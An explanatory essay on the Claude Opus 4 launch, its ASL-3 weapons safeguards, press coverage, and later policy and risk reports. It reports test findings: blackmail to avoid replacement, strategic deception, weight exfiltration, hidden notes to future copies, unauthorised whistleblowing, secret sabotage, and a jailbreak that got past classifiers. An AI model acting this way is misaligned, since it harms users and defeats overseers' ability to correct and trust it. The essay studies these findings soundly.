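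Two months before the launch, at the HumanX conference in 2025, Krieger had talked about safety more as a product manager would. He emphasised reducing unnecessary refusals and said that Sonnet 3.7 had cut them by 45%, according to HumanX. A model that refuses harmless requests is certainly a worse product, and it may push people towards less careful competitors. But refusing less often is a different goal from preventing catastrophic misuse, and the two conflicted sharply when Fable 5 launched.

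### The "race to the top"

Krieger asked his most substantial safety question in the closing conversation with Amodei. He said that people often see safety and capability as conflicting, whereas Amodei thought they could advance together. Krieger had found this idea "very inspiring", and it was one of his reasons for joining Anthropic. The company calls the wider strategy a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete to have the best safety practices.

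Amodei replied that many customers care whether a model is predictable and trustworthy. He said that making it so fits with the long-term work of keeping AI in line with human intentions. He then gave MCP as an example of a tool that Anthropic had shared with the industry, and spent most of the rest of his answer on how quickly other companies had adopted it.

His argument is convincing for faults that customers can see. Reward hacking is one such fault, and in *Taking Claude to the Next Level* Crowfoot called it "extremely trust-busting" for users. Fixing it makes the model safer and the product better. Prompt injection is similar, since it harms the customer whose files leak.

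Customers' willingness to pay for predictable models is weak evidence that they would pay for protection against a rare catastrophe. A company that buys Claude to write software gains almost nothing from a classifier that blocks bioweapons research, because if the classifier fails, most of the victims will be people who never paid for Claude. But the company does notice the drawbacks, which include extra computing and wrongly blocked questions. By September 2026, Anthropic was also charging for requests that its biology classifier blocked before Claude had written anything, a measure it said was meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

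Kaplan gave TIME a better argument that does not depend on customers wanting the safeguards. Under the RSP, Anthropic cannot release a sufficiently dangerous model until the protections are ready, so late safety work would also delay the product and could lose the company business. "We really don't want to impact customers," he said. The policy in effect gives the whole company a financial reason to finish the safeguards on time.

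There is some evidence that this worked. In its own 2026 review of the policy, Anthropic concluded that the RSP had sped up the development and use of the ASL-3 safeguards, according to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. But the same financial pressure gives the company a reason to find that a model is below the threshold, or to change the rules. As Perrigo noted, Anthropic judges its own compliance and faces no outside penalty for breaking the policy, apart from damage to its reputation. The incentive therefore lasts only as long as the company is willing to hold itself to the policy.

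Competitors adopted the general form of Anthropic's policy more readily than one of its more demanding tests. By Anthropic's count, every leading AI developer that had published a safety framework by July 2025 mentioned biological risk in it. But *Human uplift trials* (2025), an indicator in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, covered seven companies, of which only Anthropic had reported a trial with human participants.

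According to Big Technology Podcast, Krieger insisted in a live 2026 interview that Anthropic's safety warnings were material and not marketing. By the podcast's account, the interview took place in the week the government forced Anthropic to take Fable and Mythos, its most capable models, off the market.

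## How launch coverage treated the protections

Most outlets covering Opus 4 led with one of two separate risks. The first was misuse, in which a person uses the model to do harm, and Anthropic applied ASL-3 because of this risk. The second was misalignment, in which the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The evidence for misalignment came from other tests in the system card, but a few outlets wrongly presented those findings as the reason for the new safeguards.

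### Weapons first

TIME had the exclusive on ASL-3, and Perrigo opened with a warning from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan that the newest AI models might help terrorists make bioweapons or start a pandemic. Kaplan said a user could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". He added that most terrorist attacks might kill 10 or 100 people, but COVID had killed millions.

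Lovely (2025) reports in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the story went online early, disappeared and returned at about 9:45, while Krieger was on stage. Shortly before the story returned, Anthropic published its own, much drier announcement, which called ASL-3 a "precautionary and provisional action".

TIME also quoted Kaplan's doubts about whether the model was dangerous, but its emphasis was more alarming. Kaplan said that Opus 4 had done significantly better than Google search or earlier models in the trials with novices. The story gave no scores, so readers could not see that the result was within Anthropic's own limit.

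CNBC's story, carried by NBC DFW, also led with weapons but stayed closer to Anthropic's wording and mentioned the precaution near the top. Its only quotation from Kaplan was instead about a worry with delegating work to agents. He said that the more complex a task is, the more likely the model is to "go off the rails".

Outside testers went further than the news stories and tried to break the safeguards. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude 4 You* (2025) that the research group FAR AI had found a simple universal jailbreak in a six-hour test. FAR AI's Adam Gleave said that one repeatable trick in the first prompt got past the filter on users' messages, and that rephrasing a question usually got past the filter on Claude's answers. However, the dangerous material Gleave described concerned chemical weapons, which the classifiers did not yet target, so the test is weaker evidence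 about the protections against biological weapons than it first appears.

### The blackmail test

Axios, TechCrunch and Fortune led their safety stories with blackmail. In the blackmail test, Anthropic had Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

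Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system shared its values and was more capable. The rate was higher when the emails implied the new system had different values. Earlier Claude models also resorted to blackmail, but less often.

The 84% figure is easy to misread because Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When Opus 4 had other options, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, it strongly preferred them. Anthropic said such extreme actions were rare and hard to elicit in the final model, and did not seem to reflect its behaviour in ordinary use.

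Fortune explained this well. It called the test "highly contrived" and mentioned the two options, but still concluded that the model was capable of unethical strategic reasoning under such conditions, which seems fair. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* was less precise. It said the model started with less drastic efforts, although Anthropic had deliberately removed those alternatives from the test.

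### Apollo's advice against release

The same stories reported a warning from Apollo Research, an outside group Anthropic had hired to test an early version of Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company.

Axios quoted Apollo's most striking examples, in which the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. Axios ended the quotation just before Apollo said that these attempts would probably not have worked in practice. Apollo also thought the model was not capable enough for its scheming to cause a catastrophe.

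Anthropic replied that the early version was too willing to obey harmful instructions from whoever set it up, a severe problem that has since been fixed. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and some had obviously artificial details, such as a company called SocialMedia Co. Even so, Anthropic called the increase over Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

Fortune reported that Anthropic had largely fixed the obedience problem by restoring a training dataset it had accidentally left out. In the system card, Anthropic said that the omission was probably not the only cause and that fixing the problem took several kinds of changes to training.

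Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, though repeating them would have been the obvious way to check the fix. It based its belief that the model now behaved like its other models on similar tests of its own. A reader commenting on Lovely's article found it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again for the final version.

### Where reports merged the two risks

Pastor's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, in Xataka On, described the blackmail test, compared the model to HAL 9000 and said Anthropic had activated ASL-3 "in response". TechCrunch also linked the safeguards to the model's worrying behaviour. Notebookcheck said the rise in blackmail underscored why Opus 4 shipped under ASL-3 while Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2.

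This was wrong. Anthropic applied ASL-3 because of the weapons tests, and a classifier that detects bioweapons material would not stop an email threatening to expose an affair. The mistake may have come partly from an older definition. Pastor described ASL-3 as covering systems that raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show "low-level autonomous behavior", and a blackmailing agent would seem to fit that description.

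The security half of ASL-3 has some bearing on misalignment. In a few extreme tests with a fictional setting, Opus 4 copied its weights to an outside server. Anthropic said its security would prevent this in reality. Controls that slow down a thief should also slow a model trying to copy itself. Mowshowitz hoped these controls would hold, because he doubted that the late changes to Opus 4's training would be enough.

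Axios explained that the Level 3 ranking was largely about weapons and that the blackmail was a separate finding. But it also said that Level 3 meant the model posed "significantly higher risk", which left out Anthropic's uncertainty. Anthropic researcher Jan Leike had encouraged that reading by writing, in a post quoted in Axios's other launch-day story, that the model was "so strong" that the company had to turn on additional protections.

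### Who spoke about safety

The other Axios story was mainly about coding and contained little on safety beyond Leike's post. eNCA addressed safety only in its closing sentence, saying that Anthropic stressed responsible development and moved more cautiously than its competitors, and did not mention ASL-3. WIRED's conference coverage also gave the protections little attention. This is understandable for reports on a developer event, especially one where Anthropic had ruled out policy questions, but someone who read only these stories would have learned almost nothing about the safeguards.

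Kaplan was the main speaker on weapons, and Leike and Amodei answered questions about misalignment. Leike, a former OpenAI executive who led Anthropic's safety work, told Axios at the conference that "we ended up in a really good spot". He said the behaviour showed why thorough testing was needed. Amodei said testing would not be enough once models could threaten humanity, and that developers would then have to understand the workings of their models well enough to be certain they were safe. He did not think the models could threaten humanity yet.

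None of the TIME, CNBC, Axios, Fortune, Xataka On or eNCA stories quoted Krieger on the safeguards or the blackmail test. eNCA quoted him on agents and Instagram's early days. Axios put his photograph at the top of its coding story but quoted Leike on safety.

### Blame for publishing bad results

Mowshowitz thought much of the reaction was unfair to Anthropic. The company had looked for bad behaviour, found some and published it, and critics treated the results as though Anthropic had designed the model to act that way. He quoted David Manheim, who compared Anthropic to the only car company that publishes how many people its cars kill. That company would look the most dangerous, but it would also have the clearest incentive to improve. Fortune noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for releasing models with late or missing safety reports.

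The argument was particularly relevant to Anthropic's report that Opus 4 sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed the media and the police when it discovered serious wrongdoing. The model did this when it had command-line access and instructions such as "take initiative". Many people objected to an AI that might report its users. But according to Mowshowitz, others soon got models from OpenAI and xAI to do much the same thing.

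Commentators also disagreed about whether the behaviour was bad. The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish said an AI should never report users to the authorities on its own initiative, because governments could use such systems to control people. The writer Scott Alexander asked whether people really wanted the AI that replaces human employees to be unable to blow the whistle. Mowshowitz agreed with Ladish about current models, partly because of the risk of false alarms.

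His defence of Anthropic over blackmail has held up well, since later research by Anthropic found similar behaviour in models from many developers. But that doesn't make the behaviour less worrying. Cate Hall, whom Mowshowitz quoted, was disturbed that people now said "of course" a model would resort to blackmail, when the claim had recently been disputed.

Anthropic also wanted some of the attention. Willison (2026) quoted an unnamed member of its alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The team wanted results vivid enough to affect people who had never thought about misalignment. Results chosen for that purpose were likely to be repeated without their caveats.

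### How Anthropic reduced the blackmail

A year after the launch, Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which explained the behaviour and the training used to stop it. The paper concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chats in which the model did not use tools. When the model acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it seemed to fall back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In line with this, a version of Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude.

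The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the tests. This lowered the average misbehaviour rate across three tests from 22% to only 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI was refusing, the rate dropped to about 3%. The researchers got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

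Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* said that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had never blackmailed anyone in the test, whereas Opus 4 had done so up to 96% of the time. This is weak evidence that Haiku 4.5 itself had better values, because it and Sonnet 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The later models' scores are more encouraging because they had no such training, although Anthropic acknowledged that its checks could not rule out catastrophic action by Claude.

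The new training stories used in the fix were not specifically about blackmail or similar temptations, which is why the improvement was interesting. Press coverage again missed this distinction when The Next Web (2026) said the AI characters in them faced the same kinds of trap and chose differently.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the blackmail research. They put models in a simulated AI laboratory where the models had reason to object to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. No Claude model sabotaged it secretly, but Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team about it. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates do not measure how often the models would do this in real use.

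### The promise to define ASL-4

Lovely argued that Anthropic had not kept a policy commitment. In September 2023, the company had said it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and Opus 4 was now running under ASL-3.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated. An October 2024 revision had redefined the safety levels as increasingly strict sets of safeguards and dropped the requirement to define the next level in advance. After Lovely published his article, Anthropic added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4.

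Lovely answered that the original promise had been more specific and had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was approaching the next level. The current policy did not include these tests in detail. He also complained that Anthropic's main list of policy changes omitted the dropped promise, although a marked-up document linked from the same page mentioned it.

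A commenter pointed out that Anthropic might not technically have broken the promise, since it had applied ASL-3 only as a precaution. That reading is reasonable, but it does not do much to answer Lovely's broader complaint that a promise gives the public little protection if the company can remove it before having to keep it. The spokesperson replied that changes had to follow a defined process that included board approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to account.

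Just before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the insider threats its protections had to cover, which Lovely considered a more significant retreat. Mowshowitz strongly praised the decision to use ASL-3 but called the timing of this change "dangerously bad form". He said that even if the change was justified, it looked as though Anthropic had been unable to meet the original requirement on time or had found it too expensive.

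### What the policy promises now

Later policy revisions have made the argument over ASL-4 largely moot. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force at the launch, called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, a rewrite Anthropic announced in February 2026, changed that approach.

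Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong case that their systems are safe, instead of relying on numbered safety levels.

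Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment now has its own section in the policy's table of risks, so the distinction that some reporters missed in 2025 is easier to see. The company also publishes a safety roadmap, but describes its goals as public targets, not "hard commitments". This is more candid than making a firm promise and later dropping it, but it gives critics less to hold the company to.

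The policy also requires regular Risk Reports. In an earlier pilot report on Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. By August 2026, when Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), its rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also raised its rating for the more basic kind of chemical and biological weapons risk after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

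METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Amodei had reassured Axios in much the same way in 2025, and that reassurance weakens as models improve. The reviewers found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led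 them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
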